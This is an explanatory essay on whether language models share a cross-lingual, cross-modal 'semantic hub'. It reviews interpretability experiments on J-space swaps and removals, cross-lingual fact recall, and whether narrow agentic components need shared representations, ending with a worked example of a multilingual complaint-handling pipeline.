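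Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. If the right answer's score before the softmax is 3 points higher, the model chooses it 95% of the time. If the lead is 0.5, it does so 62% of the time. In both cases, a majority vote over many attempts will usually be right. Piratla and colleagues therefore took ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. On about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the average answer in other languages was indistinguishable from the average answer in the original language. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also found that searching for a fact through several languages helped every model tested.

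This is good evidence that models have learned more than a single answer shows, but it doesn't prove that they store each fact once. A model that had learned a fact well in Hindi and weakly in Hebrew would also give uncertain Hebrew answers centred on the right one. Piratla and colleagues also averaged the ECLeKTic answers over 11 languages, which can hide a consistent mistake in one of them. Models that reason in text before answering could translate the question first, so their answers are weaker evidence about whether their hidden states are shared.

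Activation patching could help distinguish failed recognition from failed retrieval. Researchers would copy the hidden states for a name from a question in the original language into the same question in another language. If this corrected the answer, the model had probably failed to recognise the name.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found evidence of failures at the output. They tested Llama-2 7B and BLOOM-560M on 2,619 facts, such as the capitals of countries. Llama-2's correct answers overlapped by 87% between English and French, but by only 62% between English and Chinese. They then used the logit lens to examine questions that Llama-2 answered correctly in English but not in another language. The right answer rose in the middle layers much as it did in successful cases, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. For example, when they asked in Chinese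 for the capital of West Germany, the model's final answer was Berlin instead of Bonn.

However, they tracked the right answer in both English and the target language, but the wrong answer only in the target language. If the wrong answer in English, "Berlin", was also rising in the middle layers, the model may not have clearly retrieved the right fact. Their averages can't rule this out, although the correct English word ranked first in many individual examples.

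Wang and colleagues also replaced the last layers with a linear function, fitted to answers the model already got right. This raised accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The last layers therefore cause some of the errors, but replacing them eliminated only about a sixth of each model's errors on net. Output failures may also matter more for familiar facts like capitals than for the obscure ones in ECLeKTic, which a model may not retrieve at all.

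### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The results for rare facts and different scripts contradict the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which every input with the same meaning reaches the same point in the hub and the model's later computation depends only on that point. If that were true, a fact learned in one language would be equally available in all of them, apart from mistakes in the output. The experiments with separate tokens also show that training on texts with the same structure doesn't always produce a hub.

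A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which models share representations of common concepts but map some inputs to them poorly, especially unfamiliar names. A question asked in two languages could then produce hidden states similar enough to pass Wu and colleagues' test, but different enough that the model recalls the fact in only one language. The hub may also help more with general operations than with recalling particular facts. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which reasoning that required no stored knowledge transferred almost perfectly between languages, while factual recall did not.

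## Which simple tasks depend on a central representation

Even if a model has a shared representation of meaning, some tasks may not need it. Simple tasks are the most likely candidates, but a task can be simple in at least three ways. A task is short if it takes few steps. "What is the capital of France?" takes one step, while "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" takes two, because the model first has to identify the country. A task is uniform if its inputs vary little, like sums that always consist of two numerals and a plus sign. A task is practised if the training text contained many examples of it. A practised task need not be uniform. Continuing a Spanish text is practised, for example, but Spanish texts vary widely.

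A model may not need a hub for tasks that are short, practised or uniform. A short task may have no intermediate result to pass on, and a practised task comes up often enough in training for the model to develop a dedicated circuit. A hub reduces the number of parts a model needs when the inputs and operations vary. To perform 4 operations on numbers in 5 notations, for example, a model needs either 20 separate circuits or 9 parts, with 5 to convert the notations into a shared format and 4 to operate on it. For a uniform task, with one notation and one operation, a single direct circuit is enough.

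The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its experiments concern the J-space, the part of a hidden state that a few J-lens word vectors can reproduce. The J-space is not the semantic hub, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the hub.

### Spanish passages and line lengths

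Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a language that was obvious from the text but never named. They swapped that language's J-lens vector with another language's while the model processed the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
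| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the reports and inferences on essentially every trial but hardly affected continuation or the detection of the foreign sentence. The number of steps can't explain the difference, since naming the language takes about as few steps as any task.

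The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in every task, so the model had this information in the J-space even when the answer didn't depend on it. But the swap covered only the question, so when the model continued the passage, it could still have used a J-space record of "Spanish" at the passage's tokens.

A second test avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eleven passages with lines of roughly constant length. To continue such a passage, the model has to track the number of characters so it can break the line in the right place. For one passage, with lines of about 46 characters, the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position, not just in the question.

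The swap didn't move the line break when the model continued the passage. It did change the model's answer from 46 to 65 when the question was about the length of a line, and from F to S when the question was about the first letter of that number. Number words were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readings during continuation, but they appeared at twenty positions for the length question and at even more for the first-letter question.

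The unmoved line break adds little by itself, because swapping two numbers can't do much when neither is present. The evidence is the absence of number words, and the lens may have been unable to read the form in which the model stored the count. The language test complements this one because the information was present there, although its swap didn't cover every position and the line-length swap did. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that practised writing can use information without going through the J-space.

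The pattern was similar for grammar. When the model had to continue a sentence that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the readings. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same sentence.

### Questions with a hidden step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate answer made the expected new answer the most probable one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

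The spider vector might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer, "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs.

They also built vectors for the hidden steps without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors accounted for only 10% to 15% of their variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values. For two-step questions, most of the effect goes through a small part of the hidden state.

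If the J-space is a common format, the same vector should work in many questions. The researchers made the same replacement of "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

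These rates are far lower than we would expect if every circuit read the same format. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps worked most reliably for countries, which were strongly present, and poorly for number words, which were weakly present. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its vectors for numbers don't line up with the vectors for number words.

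### Removing the J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time, so to find out which abilities depend on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position from the hidden state throughout a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word that was among the ten most probable next words in a normal run, so that the removal wouldn't simply block the answer. The removal had light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version reduced accuracy to nearly zero on simple two-step questions, which the model normally answered almost perfectly.

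The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Twelve of them divided as follows under heavy removal.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | One of the options given | Little or none |
| Odd one out | An item from a list | Little or none |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | Words from a passage | Little or none |
| Sentiment | A label | Little or none |
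| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | A label | Little or none |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | A fact from memory | Large loss |
| Two-step questions | A fact from memory | Large loss |
| Analogies | A missing word | Large loss |
| Caesar cipher | Decoded text | Large loss |
| Translation | New text | Large loss |
| Summaries | New text | Large loss |
| Sonnets | New text | Large loss |

A large loss here means that Sonnet 4.5 scored far below the smaller Haiku 4.5. The other two tasks were versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The model's performance dropped much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. Written steps can replace some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

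Gurnee and colleagues say that shallow classification, comparison or factual recall can solve the tasks on which performance held up. But performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, which is also mostly factual recall. Another possible explanation is that the prompt or the instructions supplied the possible answers in all five tasks that held up. The rule that protected probable next words would usually protect an option letter or a label, but not necessarily a fact that the model recalls several words before using it.

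*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before the rest of the sentence determines which one is needed. "Basketball" is not a likely next word at that point, so the removal could delete it. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with and without a list of options.

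Ordinary text prediction worsened much less than performance on the two-step questions. The predictions that changed had usually depended on something the text only implied, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases, the model still wrote a plausible but more generic continuation.

The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention heads that were best at carrying J-space content between positions. This changed the most probable next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. But the model could then report a concept the researchers had inserted only 9% of the time, down from 54%. Much ordinary prediction evidently doesn't need J-space content to move between positions.

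### When a removal test misleads

A model can still do a task after losing a representation it normally uses, if it can get the same information another way. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied this in a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose parts could communicate only through a shared workspace. One part stored who held each object, and another stored where each person was. Answering "Where is the football?" required both, because the model had to find who held the football and then where that person was.

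The models answered 98% of the two-part questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that needed only one memory fell by at most 2.3 points. This matches the pattern in Claude, although He and Wu had designed the model so that the two-part questions would need the workspace. Switching off the workspace can do more damage than the missing information explains. A predictor with access to only one memory could have scored 47% to 53% on the two-part questions, but the models scored about 20% to 29%.

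The opposite error occurred when they added a second route between the two parts. Zeroing the workspace then cost few answers, so it looked nearly unnecessary. A different test showed that the model was still using it. Suppose that in one story the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football in the kitchen. He and Wu copied the workspace message about the holder from the second story into the first. There are three possible answers:

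- "Room" if the model ignores the message.
- "Kitchen" if the message already contains the final answer.
- "Hospital" if the model combines "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is.

In the main models, which had no second route, the answer matched the third possibility in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the copied message. A similar test on Claude could show whether the tasks that survived J-space removal do not use the J-space or just have an alternative to it.

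Models can also rebuild what researchers remove. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, which passes its hidden states through the same 48 layers four times. Each pass tended to reconstruct the original content, so an edit had to continue through all the remaining passes to have its full effect. In another test, removing ten directions had an effect, though removing only one seemed to have none. If removing a representation doesn't affect a task, that is therefore weak evidence that the task doesn't depend on it, especially if the removal was small.

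### Results on open models

Anthropic invited several outside experts to reply to its work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the results with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which information becomes conscious when many otherwise separate processes can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find a close parallel because flexible tasks depend on the J-space while routine ones do not.

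Nanda's team partly replicated the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the multilingual tests, both by reading the hidden states and by changing them. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the experiments with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests the model may be less capable or his team may have made mistakes.

The two-step questions are the most important discrepancy. Swapping the hidden step worked somewhat, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vector for Paris may be close to the vector for France plus a direction for "capital city". A model could then recognise "French" from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question at the same time, and add the two to produce "Paris" without using "France" as a separate step. Nanda thinks the timing of the swaps in Claude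 counts against this explanation for Claude, but it remains plausible for the questions he used with Qwen.

Wang and Reid ran a larger set of experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and two looped models, Ouro and Huginn-0125, which reuse their layers. In both looped models, they found representations that could be put into words, affected the output and were more active in some tasks than others. So the general pattern is not limited to Anthropic's models, although the evidence that two-step questions depend on the hidden step is weaker in other models.

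Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), calling the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. Whether models are conscious is a separate question, but a related problem is that swapping J-lens vectors is bound to change some of what the model reports, because of how the vectors are defined. The inferences and two-step questions are better evidence because the swapped word is not the answer.

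### Skipping layers

A blunter way to test whether a task needs the middle layers is to remove them. Another is early exit, in which the model answers from an intermediate layer. If the model can still do the task without the middle layers, the task doesn't depend on a hub there, but a failure could come from losing anything else those layers do.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives a rough idea of what early exit would produce. In the early layers, its top words almost never included the word the model went on to write. They included it increasingly often through the middle layers, but the largest increase came in the last few. Most predictions therefore become readable late, even though removing the J-space changes relatively few of them.

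An early exit can also fail after the model has done part of the task. Wang and Reid gave Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The J-lens could still recover "Italy" at a distance of 39 layers, but in general its top word at that distance matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time.

Ouro is better suited to early exit, because its training made the hidden states at the end of each pass readable as words. The most probable word at the end of an earlier pass matched the final one up to 92% of the time, compared with only 71% one layer before the end of the last pass. By that layer the model had done almost all of its computation, so its hidden states must have been in a form that the output step couldn't decode well. Early exit therefore tests whether the model has both found the answer and converted it into words. Stopping Ouro after three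 passes also skips only a repetition of the middle layers, which have already run three times.

The number of steps in a task affects how much depth it needs. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens readings about 71% of the way through the model. The next result, 42, reached the top about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. An early exit at 75% would have come after 21 reached the top but before 42 did. To see which tasks need the hub rather than just more depth, researchers could ask the same questions in several languages and compare the effects of skipping the middle layers with those of removing only their shared features.

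### Steps, variety and practice

Naming the language of a passage depends on the J-space even though it is a short task, while keeping track of line length may not, even though it requires a running count. Tasks that use the J-space seem to share a need for flexibility. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that depends on the context. For example, if the intermediate result is "spider", the question might be about the spider's legs, its diet or its name in French.

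Practice fits the results on continuation and line breaks, but this explanation is hard to test. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that the term could even be defined this way. Under that definition, it would be circular to say that a task doesn't need the J-space because it is automatic. A separate measure of practice, such as how often a task appears in the training text, would avoid this. Translation is also a problem for the explanation, because models see a great deal of translated text, yet removing the J-space badly impaired translation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

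The inputs to He and Wu's small models were uniform, following a few fixed patterns such as "Jeff is in the room." Models whose knowledge was split between two parts still combined it through the workspace. But the trained model left the workspace nearly unused when one part could read all the records. This suggests that a model can handle uniform inputs without a shared representation if the necessary information is already in one place. The result may not extend to large models, because these small models learned very little else. A large model has to build shared representations for its other tasks, and it may use them for a uniform task simply because they are available.

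According to Nanda's review, it makes sense for circuits to share a direction for a concept when many of them produce it and many others read it. If only one circuit produces the concept and only one reads it, the two can use a private direction. On this view, whether a task uses a shared direction depends on the number of connections to the concept rather than on how easy the task is. Researchers could test this directly by training small models on the same calculation while varying the number of notations and follow-up questions they encounter.

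### From the J-space to the semantic hub

The hub is defined by meaning shared across data types, while the J-space is defined by single words. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in hidden states, so the similarity scores that support the hub hypothesis could come almost entirely from the rest.

For example, two hidden states of length 1 might each have a tenth of their squared length in the J-space. If the J-space parts are identical and the remainders are perpendicular, the cosine similarity is only 0.1, but the two inputs could have the same effect on a J-space task. The similarity rises to 0.9 if the remainders are identical and the J-space parts are perpendicular, even though the inputs could then lead to different answers.

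The J-space also depends on the vocabulary, because each J-lens vector stands for a single token. Nanda's team noticed that Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"), which appeared in the lens readings for ambiguous sentences. A model with a different vocabulary could represent the same idea without the lens showing it. A hub, by contrast, could hold meanings that have no word.

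The Jacobian lens may also miss a representation that affects the output differently in each context, even if every language shares it. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours coherent features, which are roughly directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts.

A task can be independent of the J-space and still depend on the hub. Brinkmann and colleagues found features for grammatical number and gender that are shared across many languages, and Gurnee and colleagues report that what lies outside the J-space is mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. Claude might continue a Spanish passage using grammar features that it also uses for French, none of which correspond to the word "Spanish". The continuation test therefore provides little evidence about whether ordinary writing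 depends on representations shared across languages.

The positive results apply better to the hub hypothesis, but only where the experiments cross data types. Replacing "big" with "long" using English word vectors changed a Chinese answer, and Nanda's team reproduced effects of this kind in Qwen. Murphy and Brostow found that J-lens vectors can also affect answers about images, and that the match between models extends to video models, though they had to rotate the vectors first. Most of the experiments on hidden steps used only English. They show that a model can use one representation to answer several questions, but the hub hypothesis also requires that several kinds of input produce that representation.

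The Spanish test helps explain how meaning and language can coexist in the middle layers. After the swap, Claude named French as the language but kept writing in Spanish. So the concept of a language, which the model can discuss and reason about, must be at least partly separate from whatever makes the model write in that language.

### Are models mostly shallow circuits?

On one view, a language model is mainly a large collection of shallow circuits, each of which recognises a pattern and contributes a little to the choice of the next word. Training adjusts the model to do better on each example, which favours many local solutions over one general procedure. Long chains of reasoning would then happen mostly in the text, as the model writes a word, reads it back and applies another set of shallow circuits. If this is right, many simple tasks would need no central representation, and even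 difficult tasks would need one only briefly.

The argument often relies on how little information a single word carries. A choice among 32,000 tokens carries at most 15 bits, which is very little compared with a hidden state of several thousand numbers. Critics answer that the model doesn't have to pass on all its information through the word. Through attention, each new position can also use hidden states from earlier positions, although only those from earlier layers. Shallow circuits can also implement general solutions. For example, a single-layer network can learn a method for modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) that works on sums it has never seen. Many simple circuits may also do something together that none of them does alone, as neurons do in a brain.

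The evidence from Claude supports a mixture of dedicated circuits and a central representation. Dedicated circuits would explain why line breaks don't move when researchers swap the number words, and why a single country vector works in some questions and fails in others. But circuits that run independently from input to output can't easily explain why replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs in the model's answer, or why 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order within a single pass through the model.

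Shallow circuits don't rule out a hub, either, because the hub hypothesis concerns the form in which circuits exchange results, not how much each circuit does by itself. Every layer reads from and adds to the same hidden states, and circuits need a common format if many of them are to use one circuit's output. A model could consist entirely of small circuits and still have a hub, provided that its circuits for Chinese, English and Python write their results in the same form.

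## Does a hub matter when work is split among narrow components?

Many applications split a job into narrow sub-tasks and give each one to a separate component, which may be its own model or a single call to a model. These components usually exchange only text or labels, whereas the circuits inside one model share hidden states.

Whether a hub is available depends on how developers build the system. Some send every sub-task to one general model, with a different prompt for each. If that model has a hub, the hub is available in every call, even when the sub-task doesn't need it. Others use a separate small model for each sub-task. Each small model has only the shared representations it learned in its own training, and it may have learned none.

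### The argument that simple sub-tasks need no hub

The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models should handle most of the work in agentic systems, which are programs that use language models to plan and to operate software tools. It considers the objection that large models would do better even on narrow tasks because they have a semantic hub, which small models lack the capacity for. It replies that a hub helps with complex tasks or inputs, but agentic systems break problems into sub-tasks so simple that a hub "would be of little utility". The paper reports no experiment on this point.

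The objection is weaker than the paper suggests, because a developer who chooses a small pretrained model doesn't necessarily give up the hub. The paper counts most models below 10 billion parameters as small and attributes the claim about small models to Wu and colleagues, who found most of their evidence for a hub in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Körner and colleagues could patch shared concepts in a model with only 1.7 billion.

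The paper's answer to the objection is incomplete too. Splitting a job makes each task shorter, but it doesn't make the inputs more uniform. Identifying the fault described in a complaint is a single step, yet the complaints may still come in several languages and with photographs. The argument works better for components that deal mainly with other software. A component that always calls tools in one format doesn't need to be able to write several, and a general model may occasionally use the wrong one.

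The paper also lists small models that matched or beat larger ones. According to its summary, the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two general models from 2024, at calling tools. The paper estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends using small models by default and reserving large ones for the hardest cases, such as multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgements and combining information from long texts. Reserving large models for multi-step reasoning fits the finding that Claude could hardly answer two-step questions without its J-space.

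These comparisons are good evidence that small models are enough for many sub-tasks, although many of the figures come from the models' own developers. They don't show that the sub-tasks can be done without a hub, because a small model that learned from general text before specialising may have a hub of its own.

### How much data a shared representation saves

Learning theory gives a more exact account of when a shared representation should help. Suppose that each task is to predict a number y, such as the urgency of a complaint, from d input numbers x, such as the counts of 1,000 different words. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so it has d weights to learn. But suppose that all the tasks depend on the inputs only through the same k features:

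y = w_t · (Bᵀ x) + noise

All tasks share the matrix B, which turns the d inputs into k features, and each task t has its own k weights, w_t. In this simple model, Bᵀx corresponds to the hub and w_t to a narrow component.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed a learner that first estimates B from T earlier tasks with n₁ examples each, then learns only the k weights for a new task from n₂ examples. They compared its error with that of a learner that ignores the earlier tasks:

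error when learning alone: about d / n₂

error with shared features: about dk / (n₁T) + k / n₂

The term dk/(n₁T) is the error from estimating the dk entries of B using all n₁T earlier examples together. The term k/n₂ is the error from learning the new weights. The table gives values for 1,000 inputs, 10 features and 20 earlier tasks with 2,500 examples each.

| Examples of the new task | Learning alone | With shared features |
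|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

With 500 examples, the shared features help a lot, because a linear model can't determine 1,000 weights from so few noisy examples but can estimate 10 quite well. With 100,000 examples, learning alone is better, because the remaining errors in B contribute 0.2 however much data the new task has. A developer could reduce this error by also adjusting B on the new data.

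These figures are upper bounds, not predictions, and they leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the amount of noise. The theorem also requires each earlier task to have more than about d examples and at least about as many as the new task. The second row breaks that last condition, so it only illustrates the trade-off.

The bound also applies to the average new task, when the new tasks don't favour any one feature. For a particular task, Du and colleagues can guarantee only a bound that is up to k times larger. In the first row it rises from 0.22 to 2.06, which is no better than learning alone. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, give a similar guarantee for a particular task:

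error with shared features: about dk² / N + k / n₂

Here N is the total number of earlier examples. To lower this bound to 0.22 with 500 new examples, a learner needs 500,000 earlier examples instead of the 50,000 in the table. Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that their way of estimating the features is close to the best possible.

Both results require the earlier tasks to be diverse. If none of those tasks depended on a feature, their data contain no information about it. For example, a representation learned only from tasks about product faults might leave out the customer's tone, which matters for writing a reply.

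Du and colleagues extend their analysis to small neural networks, but none of these results covers a transformer. If the same trade-off holds in transformers, a hub is most valuable for sub-tasks that have few examples and are related to many others. A busy system can collect plenty of examples for its common sub-tasks by logging its calls to a general model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for training a small specialist. The system may never collect that many examples of a rare kind of request in a less common language.

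### Narrow skills that need broad training

A narrow component can also fail to learn its task even with unlimited examples. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each of four simple tasks used its own 4 bits of a 64-bit string, and a fifth, composite task used all 16 of those bits. A few extra bits indicated which task to do.

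When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of the examples were of that task.

The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer learns the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn a rule about 16 bits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly. They still benefited from the broader training, so reusing results from an earlier layer can't be the whole explanation.

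This is a clear case of training on a narrow task preventing a network from learning it. The task involves no meanings and only one kind of input, so the intermediate results are not a semantic hub. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that narrow training often works. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

The experiment also suggests that splitting a job can replace broad training when the developer knows the right intermediate steps in advance. For the composite task, a developer could train one component on each of the four simple parities and another to combine their answers, so that each component has an easy task. The broadly trained networks learned to combine these steps on their own.

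### Cutting down a general model

Developers can also obtain a narrow model by pruning a general one, removing parts of it and then training the rest a little more. If each skill had its own neurons, they could keep the neurons for one skill and delete the others, but in the parity networks the skills were often entangled. After Michaud and colleagues pruned a network as far as they could while keeping one composite skill, brief training often partly restored another composite skill they had tried to remove. How entangled the skills were depended strongly on the network's random starting point. Additional training that penalised using many neurons separated the skills better.

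Despite this entanglement, pruning worked better than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. When the task was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy, pruning a general digit classifier took less data than either alternative to produce a network of a given size. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found the same for predicting Python code. A pruned version of Llama-3.2-1B needed less data to reach a given error than new models of similar size, including those distilled from Llama-3.1-8B.

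One explanation is that the pruned model keeps general representations that a new model would have to learn from Python alone. Another is that the pruned model has had far more training, since Meta had already trained Llama on data that the comparison doesn't count. Removing random parts of Llama worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python, once the model had recovered. So the model doesn't seem to keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons. We would expect this if many tasks share the same features.

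Michaud and colleagues connect the prospects for narrow models to a disagreement about how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, the relevant circuits should be transferable to a small specialized model without losing much. If its abilities come from a single algorithm, a specialized model that is equally good at its task may be much harder to make.

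### Networks with and without a hub

The most direct comparison of networks with and without a hub comes from research on the brain. In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) built seven kinds of small neural network with the same number of units and connections. The networks learned about 16 items through three artificial senses, comparable to an item's name, its picture and the actions it allows. The researchers designed the data so that the items' true similarities appeared only when all three senses were combined.

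Some networks connected the senses directly, without a hub. Others had a hub for each pair of senses, and others had a single hub for all three. In one version of the experiment, the networks had to produce all of an item's features from one sense's input. In a second version, they had nine narrow tasks, each with one sense as input and one as output, such as naming a picture.

For each network, Jackson and colleagues found the layer whose activity correlated best with the items' true similarities, and used that correlation as the network's score. The table shows roughly how much each design change altered the score.

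| Change in design | All features at once | Nine narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hub for each pair of senses | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Use one hub for all senses instead | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Add a layer between the senses and the single hub | no clear effect | +0.14 |

The single hub therefore improved the representation even when every task was narrow. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) adds that hubs for pairs of senses do harm even when there is also a hub for all three, because the network can then do some of its tasks without using the shared hub.

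But the networks without a hub could do the tasks too. Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph trained every network until its outputs reached the same accuracy, and in the first version the networks without a hub got there fastest. The hub helped afterwards, since networks with higher scores were also better at applying newly learned information in other contexts. A developer who only checks whether each component does its current task would miss this benefit.

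The result is suggestive for language models, but the data were tiny and artificial, and were designed to contain a structure that could be found only by combining the senses. Each network was also trained as a whole, whereas separate components have no shared training that could produce a hub between them. In *From cortical and white matter structure to meaning* (2026), a network modelled on 12 brain areas developed hub-like regions without being instructed to. But these regions formed in areas that were central in the network's wiring, and a system of separate components has a central area only if its designer includes one.

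### Complaints in five languages

In a hypothetical example, a kettle maker receives complaints in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, some with photographs. It uses four separate components to detect the language, extract the purchase date, classify the fault and write a reply. The assessments below apply these considerations to each component and are inferred from the evidence so far, not measured.

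Suppose a customer writes in Spanish, "Compré el hervidor el 3/4 y ayer empezó a oler a quemado" ("I bought the kettle on 3/4 and yesterday it started to smell of burning"). The attached photograph shows a brown mark on the kettle's base.

**Language detection** hardly needs a hub. Spelling and common words are enough to identify Spanish, and Martins and Dunn's classifier could already recognise languages from Llama's first layer.

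**Date extraction** needs a hub only for some inputs. A simple rule can find "3/4" in any of the five languages. Expressions such as "last Friday" vary more, and a component with a shared representation could learn them once instead of five times. But dates are common, so the company could probably collect enough examples to train a separate component for each language. The harder problem is that "3/4" means 3 April in Spain, while many people in the United States read it as 4 March. The label "Spanish" doesn't show which reading is correct, because it identifies a language and not a country.

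**Fault classification** benefits most from a hub. Eight kinds of fault in five languages make 40 combinations, and some will be rare. The company might have 20,000 labelled complaints in English but only 60 in Arabic, which is fewer than eight per fault on average for a classifier trained on Arabic alone. If a model represents English and Arabic descriptions of a burning smell similarly, it can apply what it learned from the English complaints to the Arabic ones. The company would still have to test each language, since some share much less with English than others. A shared representation is also more useful when there is a photograph, because the smell described in the complaint can help explain the brown mark in the picture.

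**The reply** depends on the whole complaint and has to be in the customer's language. If the model learned a refund policy in English, a shared representation could help it apply that policy when writing in Spanish. But models often fail to recall in one language what they learned in another, so it is safer to include the policy in the prompt. The component then has to relate the policy to the complaint, but it doesn't have to recall the policy from training.

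Language detection and fault classification are equally short tasks. They differ in how much their inputs vary in ways that don't affect the answer, and in how many examples there are of each kind of input.

### What is lost between components

The pieces of information that components exchange can matter as much as the components themselves. Suppose that a separate model examines the photograph and gives a 45% probability to a scorch mark and 55% to a harmless stain. The customer's words are four times as likely if the kettle is scorched as if it is stained. If the photograph and the words are independent evidence, the probability of a scorch mark is:

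(0.45 × 4) / (0.45 × 4 + 0.55) = 0.77

If the image component passes on only its most likely label, "stain", the next component doesn't receive the information that "stain" was only slightly more likely than the alternative. If it instead uses the fact that such labels are right 90% of the time, the same calculation, with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.45 and 0.55, gives a probability of only 0.31, and the system chooses the wrong fault. The company could prevent this by passing on the probabilities as well as the label, which doesn't require the two components to share a hidden space.

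The reply component also loses information if it receives only "Spanish, 3 April, overheating", which leaves out whether the customer is angry or wants a repair instead of a refund. The simplest remedy is to pass on the original message and photograph too. But then the reply component has to interpret them again, so it needs much of the general understanding that splitting the work was supposed to make unnecessary.

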